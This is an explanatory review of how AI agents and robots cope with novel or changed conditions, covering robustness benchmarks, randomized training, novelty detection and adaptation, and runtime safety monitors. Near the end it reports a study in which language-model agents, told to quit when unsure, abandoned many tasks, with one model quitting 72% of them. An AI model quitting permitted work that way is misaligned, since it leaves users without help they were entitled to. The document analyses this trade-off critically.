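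Scoring may also explain part of the 40-point loss. In one test, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and only a call to a new tool named "cou_info.cap" counts as correct. The model called "country_info.capital", the right answer in the original task, and got no credit, though a real user might have found that answer acceptable. Tests with abbreviated names like this one caused the largest losses in the group.

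Larger models were not reliably more robust. LoopTool's 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its 8-billion-parameter model on undisturbed tasks (78% against 71%) but lower after runtime errors (38% against 42%).

Zhou and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on tasks with 16 of the 22 disturbances. They left out the six runtime errors because these occur only when a tool runs and can't be written into a fixed set of training examples. The table compares this model with the original and with one that other researchers trained the same way on tasks without disturbances.

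| Model | Undisturbed tasks | Misleading tool information | Runtime errors | Gap for runtime errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.8% | 16.2% | 37.1% | 23.7 |
| Clean training | 63.8% | 18.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 |
| Half disturbed | 65.8% | 29.5% | 42.6% | 23.2 |
| Fully disturbed | 64.3% | 31.2% | 41.2% | 23.1 |

Fully disturbed training reduced the runtime-error gap by about 27%, from 31.5 points with clean training to 23.1, even though the model had never practised with runtime errors.

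### Did the training teach persistence?

Zhou and colleagues explain this surprising gain by persistence. In their view, practice with awkward inputs made the model more willing to try again after an error. Their counts of failures allow a check. Six runtime errors on 199 tasks make 1,194 tests, with these outcomes:

| After the error, the model made | Clean training | Fully disturbed training |
|---|---|---|
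| A correct call | 386 | 492 |
| A wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No call | 380 | 240 |

The second model made 954 further calls and got 52% of them right, while the first made 814 and got 47% right. At the first model's accuracy, the second would have made about 452 correct calls. Roughly 66 of its 106 extra correct calls therefore came from calling more often, and the other 40 came from higher accuracy. This assumes that the additional calls were no harder to get right than the rest.

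It is less clear that the disturbances taught the model to persist. The gap was 23.7 points before any of this training, 31.5 after clean training, and 23.1 after disturbed training. Perhaps clean training teaches a model to give up, because its tools never fail, and disturbed training merely avoids that effect. Counting how often the original model gave up would help to settle the question. Also, if disturbances teach persistence, twice as many should teach more of it, but the half-disturbed model did about as well after runtime errors as the disturbed one.

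The benchmark also overstates how useful persistence is. Each error disappears after the first call, and a model earns full credit for repeating the correct call even after an error for invalid or expired credentials. A real service would reject the call again, and a sensible agent would ask for new credentials. In a separate test where timeouts recurred up to three times, the clean-trained model's success rate fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. Running the disturbed-trained model on that test would measure its persistence better.

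There is firmer evidence that some of the benefit carries over to new disturbances. Zhou and colleagues trained a model only on observation and action disturbances, and its accuracy with misleading tool information was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% after training without disturbances. Including misleading information in a training set of the same size raised accuracy to 30.3%. Training on other disturbances therefore gave a little over a third of the improvement gained when the training included misleading information.

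### Raising the noise gradually

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, did include tool failures in training. Their method, NoisyAgent, makes simulated users vague, inconsistent or long-winded, and makes tools return errors or incomplete, misleading or redundant results. The agent attempts each task several times, sometimes with noise and sometimes without. When the two success rates differ by less than 5 points, NoisyAgent makes the noise harsher and adds it to more attempts, up to half of the total. This resembles ADR, except that the agent also keeps practising in clean conditions.

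The method was tested on six kinds of customer-service and booking tasks from a separate benchmark of noisy conditions. The table shows the average success rate across the six.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.5% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

Ordinary training produced more than half of the improvement, and noise added another 4 to 5 points. Chen, Cai and colleagues also report gains on clean benchmarks, so the noise may have helped partly by making practice harder. If so, greater robustness does not explain all of the improvement in noisy conditions.

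### Generated worlds and coarse simulators

Randomization varies a simulator that people have built, whereas a learned world model generates the simulation itself by predicting what an agent's sensors would show next. Waymo (2026), the self-driving car company, announced such a model in February. It adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes, to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It can simulate events that are almost impossible to record in quantity, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. A Waymo spokeswoman said in Transport Topics, a trade publication, that the model lets the company explore situations its fleet "never directly observed" and that it will help Waymo expand safely to new places. No measured reduction in errors or crashes supports that expectation yet.

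Such a model could make the first sense of "more situations" much less of a problem, since a car could practise for states that are possible but rare. The risk is that a scene looks right but behaves wrongly. A generated flood may have convincing reflections but give the tyres too much grip, so the car would learn to brake wrongly. Such errors are probably most likely for the rarest events, where there are few recordings to check against. One useful test would be to exclude the fleet's recordings of a fairly rare event from the model's training, generate the event, and compare the result with the recordings.

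Robotics researchers also use generated video. He and Xu describe DreamGen, a 2025 system that generates videos of a robot at work and then infers the actions that would have produced them. They warn that errors in geometry, physics or the inferred actions pass into the training data, and they list physical validation of world models as an open problem.

A less demanding alternative is to train in many rough simulators instead of one realistic one. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, says that training in high-fidelity simulations can take months or years for military systems, and that the resulting autonomy is still vulnerable to unknown situations. It also says that an adversary is often impossible to model precisely. A single high-fidelity simulator also has the same errors every time, so a policy can come to depend on them. If a hundred rough simulators have different errors, a policy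 must work despite those errors to score well in most of the simulators. DARPA's TIAMAT programme has helped fund research on imperfect simulators, including *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025).

The argument fails when all the simulators leave out the same thing. A hundred simulators without sensor noise would not have prepared the underwater vehicle for the sea. Akkaya and colleagues combined the two approaches. They calibrated the hand carefully, which improved performance significantly, but matched the cube's physics only roughly and left the rest to randomization. It seems sensible to model accurately what is easy to measure and vary what is not.

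### Evidence from the real world

Some of the clearest evidence comes from the vision part of the Rubik's cube system. Akkaya and colleagues trained one network with randomized images and one without, then tested both on real images.

| Training images | Error in the cube's orientation, simulated | Error in the cube's orientation, real |
|---|---|---|
| Not randomized | 4.0° | 128.8° |
| Randomized | 6.5° | 7.8° |

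The network without randomization was better in simulation and useless in reality.

The benefit also depends on what designers vary. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested five factors on real robots. Varying the camera position and the table height helped more than varying the background, the lighting or the clutter on the table, and varying all five worked best.

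Results are weaker for objects that simulators model badly. He and Xu describe a robot that learned to handle cloth in randomized simulations. On real cloth, it succeeded about 90% of the time at the easiest task, but only 40% at folding diagonally and 47% at hanging the cloth up. They conclude that increasing the randomization does the least to narrow the gap between simulation and reality when objects are soft.

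He and Xu also graded one main claim from each of 185 papers on robot transfer, including papers on methods other than randomization. In 145 of them, the comparison isolated the factor that was supposed to help. Only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication of any. With ten trials per policy, as in OpenAI's experiments, a rise from 2.7 successes to 13.3 is convincing, but many smaller differences would not be.

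Most of these robots also moved from a simulator to a laboratory their designers knew well. The designers could look at the real robot, table and cube before deciding what to vary, which is impossible for an environment nobody has seen. The evidence for language-model agents is further from real use, because both AgentRobustBench and NoisyAgent were tested with artificial disturbances.

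## Can an agent detect a change and adapt to it while working?

When training has not prepared an agent for a change, the agent has to adapt while working. Researchers usually divide this into three steps. The agent detects that something no longer fits what it learned, characterizes the change by working out what is different, and accommodates it by finding a way to succeed again. Suppose someone changes the lock on a door that a robot uses. The robot detects the change when its yellow key stops working, characterizes it by finding that the blue key works instead, and accommodates it by fetching the blue key from then on.

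Ordinary reinforcement learning can adapt to a change without separating the steps. Poor rewards gradually make the old behaviour less likely, and the agent eventually finds something better through random variation. But Holder and colleagues point out that such methods typically need millions of iterations, which is impractical without a large-scale simulator. In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested this same change of lock in a small grid world. An agent that used PPO, the standard algorithm, needed 2.25 million steps to recover, which would take about 26 days at one step per second.

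### How SAIL-ON tested agents

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme (2019–2023) sought faster methods. It selected ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them, with a firewall that hid the evaluators' changes from the designers. Each trial was a series of games or other tasks. The first tasks were normal. The evaluators then introduced a change, without telling the agent when, and kept it in every remaining task. A baseline agent with no special mechanism for novelty did the same series. By the end of the programme, each team's agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three domains and a military simulation.

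An agent got credit for detection only if it raised the alarm after the change and never before it. This rule is strict, because an agent with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each game would lose credit in 18% of its trials during the first 20 normal games.

Two ratios measured how well agents adapted. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) compares the adaptive agent after the change with the baseline before it. Performance task improvement (PTI) compares the two agents after the change:

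NRP = adaptive agent's score after ÷ baseline's score before

PTI = adaptive agent's score after ÷ (adaptive agent's score after + baseline's score after)

Suppose the baseline wins 80% of games before the change and 30% after, and the adaptive agent wins 60% after. NRP is 60/80 = 0.75, so the adaptive agent wins three quarters as often as the baseline did before the change. PTI is 60/(60 + 30) = 0.67; a value of 0.5 would mean that the agent only matched the baseline after the change. Evaluators also calculated both ratios for the first 10% of tasks after the change, and PTI for the last 10%, to see how quickly agents recovered.

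Neither ratio measures adaptation alone. If the adaptive agent had also won 60% of games before the change, it would have the same NRP without adapting. If the baseline's score falls to zero, any agent that wins even 1% of its games gets a perfect PTI of 1.

### Repairing a model that predicts wrongly

Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, describe HYDRA, an agent that plans with an explicit model of its environment. People write the general model once for each environment, and the software adds the details of the current situation from its observations. Because the model predicts what each plan should lead to, HYDRA can measure how wrong it was:

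C = Σ γⁱ × (distance between the observed and expected states at step i)

C is the inconsistency. The discount factor γ gives later steps less weight because small errors build up over time. If C exceeds a threshold, HYDRA treats the environment as changed and searches for an edit that would have made its model predict what happened.

Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, connected HYDRA to two military simulators, one more realistic than the other. Aircraft had to destroy a radar station and avoid a surface-to-air missile launcher. One of the changes was a longer missile range, which HYDRA handled like this:

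1. It planned a route just outside the missiles' known range, and its model predicted that the aircraft would survive.
2. The missiles shot the aircraft down. Each lost aircraft adds 10 to the inconsistency, which rose to 20.
3. HYDRA tried single edits to its model, such as a missile range one grid cell longer or shorter, and calculated the inconsistency again for each.
4. Adding one cell to the range removed 95% of the inconsistency, so HYDRA kept that edit. When several edits work equally well, it keeps the smallest.
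5. It planned the next battle with the repaired model and took a route farther from the launcher.

The search took 74 seconds, and repairs for other changes took 7 to 51 seconds. A patch of severe weather required repairs after three battles because it could have been almost anywhere along the route.

Each campaign had 20 battles, with a change in one randomly chosen battle. The table shows how often the aircraft destroyed the target after three of the changes. The baseline was HYDRA without detection or repair.

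| Change | Baseline, realistic simulator | HYDRA, realistic simulator | HYDRA, simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer missile range | 0% | 9% | 100% |
| Target that takes more hits to destroy | 0% | 64% | 100% |
| Severe weather on the route | 0% | 71% | 85% |

In the first row, HYDRA rarely completed the mission in the realistic simulator, but 64% of its aircraft survived, compared with none of the baseline's. Chao and colleagues had weighted the inconsistency score to prioritize aircraft survival. Chance also interfered with the repairs. Aircraft inside the missiles' range sometimes escaped and sometimes didn't. HYDRA's model predicted that all of them would survive, and no available edit could account for losing only one.

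HYDRA could edit only five kinds of facts, which the designers chose by hand: areas of bad weather, no-fly zones, protected sites near a target, missile ranges and how many hits an enemy unit can take. Searching every variable in the model would have taken too long. The list closely matches the tested changes, so the test involved less surprise than SAIL-ON's firewall was meant to ensure.

One change not on the list was the arrival of advanced enemy jets. HYDRA often attributed their attacks to a longer missile range, so it kept its aircraft farther from the launcher, which happened to keep them away from the jets too. The response worked despite the wrong diagnosis, but it would presumably fail if the jets started to patrol the new route.

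### The smallest change that explains the evidence

HYDRA settles on one repair at a time, whereas Coltrane keeps several explanations and updates the probability of each as evidence arrives. Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues tested Coltrane in Monopoly in *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*. When none of its explanations could plausibly have produced what it observed, Coltrane generates new ones by making small edits to the old ones. The preference for small edits assumes that a change usually leaves most of the environment as it was.

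Some changes are obvious at once. A single roll of 8 rules out an ordinary six-sided die, but a loaded die takes more rolls to detect. Suppose it lands on 1, 2 or 3 in 70% of rolls. Seven low rolls out of ten are weak evidence of loading, because a fair die produces at least that many 17% of the time. With 100 rolls, a fair die would produce at least 70 low ones only about once in 25,000 tries.

In one test, all the red properties cost a quarter of their usual price and charge ten times their usual rent. When a player lands on one of them, Coltrane detects the unexpected price and generates several explanations. The price may have changed for that property alone, for all the red ones, for that side of the board or for the whole board. If a second red property is also cheap and a yellow one on the same side is not, the most likely explanation is that only red properties changed. Coltrane generates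 similar explanations for the high rents. The planner looks for properties with a high ratio of rent to price. For red properties, that ratio is now 40 times its normal value, so they become the planner's main target.

Coltrane played 100 games with each of eleven changes, and another 100 with its detection switched off. The table shows five of them.

| Change | Games until Coltrane identified it | Wins with detection off | Wins with detection on |
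|---|---|---|---|
| Red properties cheaper, with higher rents | 2 | 43 | 64 |
| Boardwalk takes up ten spaces | 4 | 39 | 61 |
| Boardwalk and Park Place swap positions | 2 | 45 | 40 |
| Players roll one die | 100 | 52 | 59 |
| Repair cards cost more | Never | 45 | 38 |
| All eleven changes | – | 484 of 1,100 | 545 of 1,100 |

The first two changes account for 43 of the 61 extra wins, and they are the only ones whose individual effects are statistically significant. Identifying a change quickly did not help when the change gave a player little reason to switch strategy, as with the swap in the third row.

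Loyall and colleagues chose those changes themselves. Independent evaluators then ran about 120 trials with changes the team had not seen. Coltrane reported a change in 66% of the games that contained one. It won 50.0% of its four-player games before the changes and 51.8% after, even though its opponents had rules written specifically for each change. But the evaluators report no comparison with detection switched off, so it is unclear how much of this success came from adapting. Coltrane did worse in a version of Minecraft where the agent has to build a pogo stick, finishing the job in only 34% of games after a hidden change.

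*Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that edits a model written in an ordinary programming language. The paper reports that this version can restore performance to its old level or better, again with a formal external evaluation.

### Relearning only what broke

HYDRA and Coltrane make a new plan whenever their model changes, so a correction takes effect almost immediately, but an agent with a learned policy has to retrain. Balloch and colleagues tried to shorten the retraining with WorldCloner, which combines a PPO policy with a list of learned rules, such as "using the yellow key at this door unlocks it". WorldCloner treats two consecutive failures of the same rule as a sign of change. It can correct a rule after a single observation, and then trains the policy on 60% real experience and 40% simulated from the rules.

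The table shows the number of real steps each of three agents needed to recover, averaged over three runs. DreamerV2 learns a neural model of its environment and trains its policy entirely inside that model.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
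| Deadly lava becomes harmless, which opens a shortcut | 139,000 | Never | 83,000 |

WorldCloner adapted to the first two changes in roughly half the time PPO took. DreamerV2 was at least as fast as WorldCloner on both, but it used over 200 times as many policy updates on the first. Even WorldCloner took close to a million steps to recover from a changed lock. It could correct its rule about the yellow key almost at once, but it still had to explore until it tried the blue key at the door and learned that it worked, and then retrain its policy.

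The last row shows that agents can also miss changes that would help them. An agent that has learned to walk around the lava has no reason to touch it again. WorldCloner and PPO found the shortcut only because their actions still varied a little, and both took more than 25,000 steps to react.

*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) reduces relearning further. Its agent follows a plan, and when one step fails, it uses reinforcement learning to replace only that step. The agent earns a reward for reaching any state from which the rest of the plan can continue. It also distinguishes new objects and actions from familiar ones and tries the new ones more often.

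In one test of RAPid-Learn, the agent could collect rubber only by placing a tap in front of a new kind of tree while standing one block away. The planner had no term for "one block away", so editing its facts could not have produced the solution. The agent found it by trial and error in about 28,500 steps, but agents using two methods that adapted the whole policy never found it. When trees could be cut down only with an axe that the agent first had to find, one version of RAPid-Learn needed 2,350 steps, while the other two methods needed 98,000 and 557,000.

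RAPid-Learn handles only changes that make a step fail, so it would also miss the shortcut across the lava. Each attempt begins with a fresh copy of the environment, and a physical robot could rarely practise thousands of steps that way. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that such practice costs far more outside a simulator.

### Robots that adapt in under a second

A walking robot that steps onto ice can't stop to practise. In rapid motor adaptation, a method that Ashish Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021 for a four-legged robot, the learning happens beforehand. During the first stage of training, in simulation, the policy receives a short code that summarizes conditions the robot cannot sense directly, such as friction, the weight of its load and the strength of its motors. In the second stage, another network learns to estimate that code from the robot's recent movements and commands.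 For example, if a leg slides farther than the command should have moved it, the floor is probably slippery.

On the real robot, the policy uses these estimates, which are based on about the last half-second. The robot adapts because its estimate of the conditions changes, while the networks stay the same. OpenAI's robot hand similarly appeared to work out the size of the cube it was holding. This adaptation is fast because all the trial and error happened in training, but it depends on training having included similar conditions. A robot that has only practised with different floors and loads may be unable to form a useful estimate if a leg breaks.

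LocoFormer, a 2025 successor by Min Liu and colleagues, is trained on a large variety of computer-generated robot bodies, and its memory spans several attempts instead of a fraction of a second. It can control robots that were not in its training, cope with failed motors, and use a fall in one attempt to walk better in the next.

### People and agents in Angry Birds

People detected changes far more often than agents did in NovPhy, the Angry Birds test with eight changes and five physical situations. Gamage and colleagues recruited 47 people, none of them experienced players, and gave them series of one to four normal levels followed by four with a change. The players correctly detected the change in 96% of series, almost always on the first changed level. Among agents that had to detect changes for themselves, the best did so in 45%.

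Other agents learned the game beforehand, and the researchers told them when the change began. The table compares people with three versions of a deep Q-network. NAPPING is an add-on designed to handle novelty. The figures are success rates on the second half of the changed levels, after people had practiced on two levels and agents on twenty.

| Change | People | Fixed policy | Policy that keeps learning | With NAPPING |
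|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects have a new colour | 95% | 65% | 66% | 79% |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 6% | 21% | 73% |
| An existing updraft gets stronger | 78% | 7% | 13% | 56% |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 10% | 24% | 75% |
| The slingshot moves to the other side | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gravity is upside down | 92% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| The updraft becomes a downdraft | 78% | 7% | 9% | 45% |
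| A storm starts after the first bird | 76% | 27% | 21% | 21% |
| Average | 84% | 15% | 19% | 44% |

Continued learning added only 4 percentage points on average, while NAPPING nearly tripled the success rate of the fixed policy. With the magnetic objects, the agent with NAPPING did better than people, but only with more practice. The zeros occurred because all three versions aimed with a supplied trajectory calculator that assumed a normal slingshot and normal gravity, and none could change the calculator.

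### Does an agent need to know what changed?

Holder and colleagues conclude from SAIL-ON that performance after a change did not depend directly on accurate detection, and that the teams' methods for characterizing changes did not significantly help agents adapt. These findings seem to make detection and characterization less important. In the AGNI tests of command-line agents, however, a strong model diagnosed changes better than a weaker one that noticed them just as often, and agents regained most of their lost success when told exactly what had changed.

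One likely reason for the difference is the choice of changes. Some SAIL-ON agents could score well without detecting the change because their methods did not rely on what had changed. AGNI, however, discarded changes that agents could handle without adapting.

The two projects also required different kinds of knowledge. In the last phase of SAIL-ON, agents had to describe each change in a shared vocabulary based on the eight types. Knowing that a change concerns "objects" rarely helps an agent decide how to respond. In AGNI, a diagnosis counted only if it was specific enough to guide a response. HYDRA's mistake about the enemy jets would count against it under SAIL-ON's standard, even though the mistake led to a workable plan.

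An agent's ability to adapt also depends on how much time it has. SAIL-ON's agents often had many games after a change to learn from their results. A command-line agent had to succeed within a single run, which left much less opportunity for trial and error and made a good diagnosis more important.

An agent can detect a change and still fail to adapt to it. In one of Coltrane's Minecraft tests, the only change was the material of the outer wall. Coltrane detected it every time but scored zero, apparently because its planner ran out of time considering so many changed blocks. In some NovPhy situations, human players who took longer to notice a change also did worse. But when the stronger updraft required only a slightly different aim, players succeeded equally often whether or not they had noticed it.

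These differences probably explain most of the conflict, and an experiment could check. Researchers could give the same agent, facing the same change, one of five messages:

- nothing
- a warning that something has changed
- the type of change
- the exact cause
- a false cause that calls for the same response

If knowing the type of change helps the agent no more than a warning alone, but knowing the exact cause helps a lot, the two findings are compatible. If the benefit of knowing the cause shrinks when the agent gets more attempts, time is part of the explanation. And if a false cause helps as much as the true one, the agent needs to respond correctly more than it needs to know the true cause, at least until the environment changes again.

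### What adapting can cost

An agent that is ready to revise its model will sometimes do so when nothing has changed. In the realistic military simulator, HYDRA's false-alarm rate was 22% in the missile-range test and 17% in the test with the tougher target. Before the changes, it destroyed the target in 78% and 83% of battles, while the baseline always did, so HYDRA's failure rate equalled its false-alarm rate in each test. HYDRA may have failed because it "repaired" a correct model, or failures due to chance may have set off the alarms. Chao and colleagues say that HYDRA's model did not yet capture all the simulator's normal randomness, which fits either explanation.

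Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms. If a rule fails by chance 10% of the time, two independent failures in a row happen only 1% of the time. But an agent that waits for two failures has to fail at least twice before it responds to a real change, and for HYDRA a failure could mean losing more aircraft.

Adapting can also erase what the agent already knew. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new abruptly destroys earlier skills. Common remedies mix old examples into the new training or restrict how much training can change the parts of the network that matter most for old tasks. Whether old knowledge survives also depends on the agent's design. WorldCloner deletes its rule about the yellow key when the lock changes, so it would have to relearn the rule if the old lock returned. RAPid-Learn always tries the original step first and uses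 the learned replacement only if that fails, so it keeps the old skill.

Fast adaptation may be most dangerous when an opponent controls the evidence. HYDRA redrew its map of the missiles' range after one battle, so an enemy who brought in a longer-range missile for one day could keep HYDRA's aircraft away from an area long afterwards. HYDRA also accepted news reports as observations. After a report that an attack had destroyed a protected site near the target, it called off almost all later attacks there. An enemy could therefore shield a target by planting such a report.

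None of these experiments included an opponent that tried to teach the agent something false. Coltrane keeps several explanations open, which might offer some protection because it could return to its original model when later evidence supported it. A proper test would need opponents that learn to mislead the agent while it adapts. The opponents that beat the Go programs had trained against frozen copies of them, so those attacks don't show how an agent that keeps learning would fare.

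## Can the range of situations be narrowed instead?

A driverless taxi must detect whether a traffic light is red, but not the position of every leaf on the trees behind it. If it ignores the leaves, it has far fewer situations to learn. Designers can also limit where an agent works, give it a safe way to stop, or let it ask a person for help. The world stays just as varied, so each method needs a reliable way to tell which situations the agent can ignore or leave to someone else.

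### Ignoring differences that don't matter

State abstraction shrinks the state space by grouping states "in a way that does not change anything important" (*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, 2026). The underwater vehicle's bounding boxes were a hand-made example.

Bisimulation is one of the strictest forms. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it, two states s and s′ can share a group only if every action a earns the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group C:

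r(s, a) = r(s′, a)

Σ P(u | s, a) = Σ P(u | s′, a), adding up over all states u in C

Suppose a warehouse robot can be in any of 200 positions, at any of five battery levels, and the tape on the floor is either white or yellow. That makes 2,000 states. In the training warehouse, the colour of the tape affects neither the rewards nor what happens next, so the robot can group states that differ only in tape colour and learn about just 1,000 groups.

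The robot then moves to a warehouse where yellow tape marks a slippery floor. Crossing a taped area earns 10 points, falling costs 10, and a detour always earns 4. The robot crosses safely 90% of the time on white tape, for an average of 8 points, but only 30% of the time on yellow tape, for an average of −4. If half the areas have each colour, the results are:

| Robot | What it does | Average points |
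|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | Crosses everywhere | 2 |
| Retrained, still ignores colour | Takes every detour | 4 |
| Retrained, distinguishes colours | Crosses white areas and avoids yellow ones | 6 |

More training cannot get the second robot past 4 points. It needs to know the colour, which its camera still detects, but the grouping removes that information before it reaches the policy.

An agent can also learn which situations to group together. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, trained agents to compress what they had seen into a short summary that could predict rewards and the next summary, without having to reproduce the camera image. On six simulated control tasks with distracting videos in the background, these agents averaged 701, compared with 277 for DreamerV3, which learns to reproduce its images.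 The test videos had not appeared in training, so the agents had learned to ignore backgrounds in general.

An earlier method based on bisimulation scored only 68 on the same tasks, so a sound definition does not guarantee a good method. A larger network may be able to represent some irrelevant detail and still perform well. In two robot-arm tasks with still backgrounds, a version of DreamerV3 with three times as many parameters did about as well as the new method. Freed and colleagues warn that information an agent discards for one task may be essential for another, so the agent has to learn a new summary when the reward changes.

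Sorting situations into fewer groups can help an agent in unfamiliar places. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) illustrates this with the children's game of "hot and cold". An agent on an endless grid is told only whether each move took it closer to a goal. It needs to distinguish just eight directions of movement rather than infinitely many positions, so what it learns near the goal also works from far away.

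Their analysis includes a formula for the average share of its time that an agent spends in groups it never visited in training. With N groups and T training steps, that share is:

(N − 1) / (T + N − 1)

After 1,000 steps, it is about 1% with 10 groups and 50% with 1,000 groups. The formula assumes that how often the agent visits a group in training is unrelated to how often it visits later, which is pessimistic for most real changes.

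But with too few groups, the agent can't express a good policy. In the hot-and-cold game, agents that remembered only their last one or two steps did significantly worse than agents that remembered four. A grouping may also look valid only because of where the agent went in training. Mustakim and Lehnert describe a row of positions with a reward at the left end. If the agent always walks right, it never sees a reward, so their definition allows it to treat the whole row as a single state.

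### Limiting where the agent works

An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. The idea comes from automated car safety. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) quotes the European aviation regulator's version, which includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day.

To write one, engineers list attributes such as road type and weather, then state which values they permit. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) gives the example of automated trucks that drive between freight hubs. Their domain includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. While a truck is driving, its software compares the current conditions, as its sensors measure them, with this specification:

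inside the domain = (road is a motorway or slip road) and (snowfall is not heavy)

If heavy snow puts an automated truck outside its operational design domain, the truck has to limit what it does or bring itself to a state of minimal risk, for example by pulling over. This requires the sensors to classify the snow correctly, the software to detect that the truck has left its domain, and the truck to carry out the manoeuvre. If it snows heavily during 1% of 10,000 hours of driving and the sensors miss 5% of that time, the trucks spend five hours driving in heavy snow without detecting it. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) notes that methods for measuring current conditions remain largely unstandardized.

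The check can miss a condition that nobody listed, even if every sensor works perfectly. If wildfire smoke drifts across the motorway, the road type is still permitted and there is no snow, so the result is "inside the domain" however thick the smoke is. A gravel road would fail the check because it is not a permitted road type. A list of permitted values therefore protects against unexpected values of a listed attribute, but not against an attribute that nobody listed.

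Engineers can reduce this problem by listing effects as well as causes. A rule that requires 200 metres of visibility would cover smoke, fog and dust without naming them, though it would not cover oil on the road.

Designers can also test which attributes matter. In *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, Lanus and Freeman describe a method that leaves one combination of conditions out of the training data, trains a new model, and checks whether it does worse on that combination. For a system that finds aircraft in satellite images, the resolution, type of landscape and hour of day all affected performance, while a measure of camera angle did not. But the method can test only recorded attributes. Lanus and Freeman add that designers resist defining boundaries because they often want a system that can handle new settings.

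A narrow domain also makes the system less useful. When heavy snow is forecast, the freight company has to delay the truck or find a human driver.

### Stopping when something looks unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution detector scores each observation by how much it differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, so it does not need a list of conditions. The system then switches to a fallback, such as stopping or using a simpler controller. The agent doesn't have to work out what has changed, as it would if it were trying to adapt.

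*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes several ways to set the threshold from successful runs. One of them works like this:

1. Record a number of successful runs, say 99, that were not used for training.
2. Take the highest score from each run and sort these 99 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, say 5%, and use the 95th score as the threshold.

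A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm. Accepting a higher false alarm rate lowers the threshold, so the detector catches more failures but also interrupts more successful runs.

This guarantee does not cover missed changes, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that nobody can guarantee detection without either examples of failure or assumptions about the unfamiliar conditions. The guarantee also does not cover unnecessary alarms in unfamiliar conditions that the agent could have handled.

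Even a good detector can do more harm than good if failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs would end in failure, each failure loses 20 points, and each stop loses 5 points but always prevents the failure.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Saved | Cost of stops | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 50 | 160 | 290 | −130 |
| Less sensitive | 5 | 10 | 100 | 75 | +25 |

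The sensitive monitor catches more failures, yet the company would be better off without it. *RESCUE* (2026) found the same problem in tests of robots that follow spoken or written instructions. It compared outcomes with and without an intervention, using 1,562 runs and 128,340 alternative continuations. Some monitors that did well on the usual measures did more harm than good once the comparison included false alarms, timing and the drawbacks of intervening.

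Stopping isn't always possible, either. A power network has to keep running, so *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) uses a conventional optimization program as the fallback, which takes over from the learned policy when a measure of uncertainty is high. The fallback removed most of the extra cost from violating the network's limits in critical states, but the system needed it in most test episodes. At one threshold, it was active in 75.8% of episodes and removed 94.0% of that cost. At a higher threshold, it was active in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0%.

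A fallback must also start early enough. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going, and a drone that cuts its motors falls. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a design that repeatedly calculates which states the system could reach in the next few moments. If any of these states is unsafe, a safety controller takes over while it can still avoid that state.

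Language-model agents can often stop more easily, by declining to continue. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions and potentially harmful tools, such as bank transfers. Telling the models they must quit if they could not rule out harm or lacked the information to act safely raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3. Their average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Telling them only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17.

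Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, but the model quit 72% of the tasks. Its helpfulness hardly changed, probably because it was already only about 1 out of 3. These tasks were designed to make agents fail, so quitting would probably reduce helpfulness more in ordinary work. Another language model did the scoring, so the size of the effects is somewhat uncertain.

### A mathematical case for asking

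An agent that stops leaves the task unfinished. If it can ask someone what to do, it may finish the task and learn from the answer. Asking is especially valuable when some mistakes are permanent, because the agent can't safely find them by trial and error.

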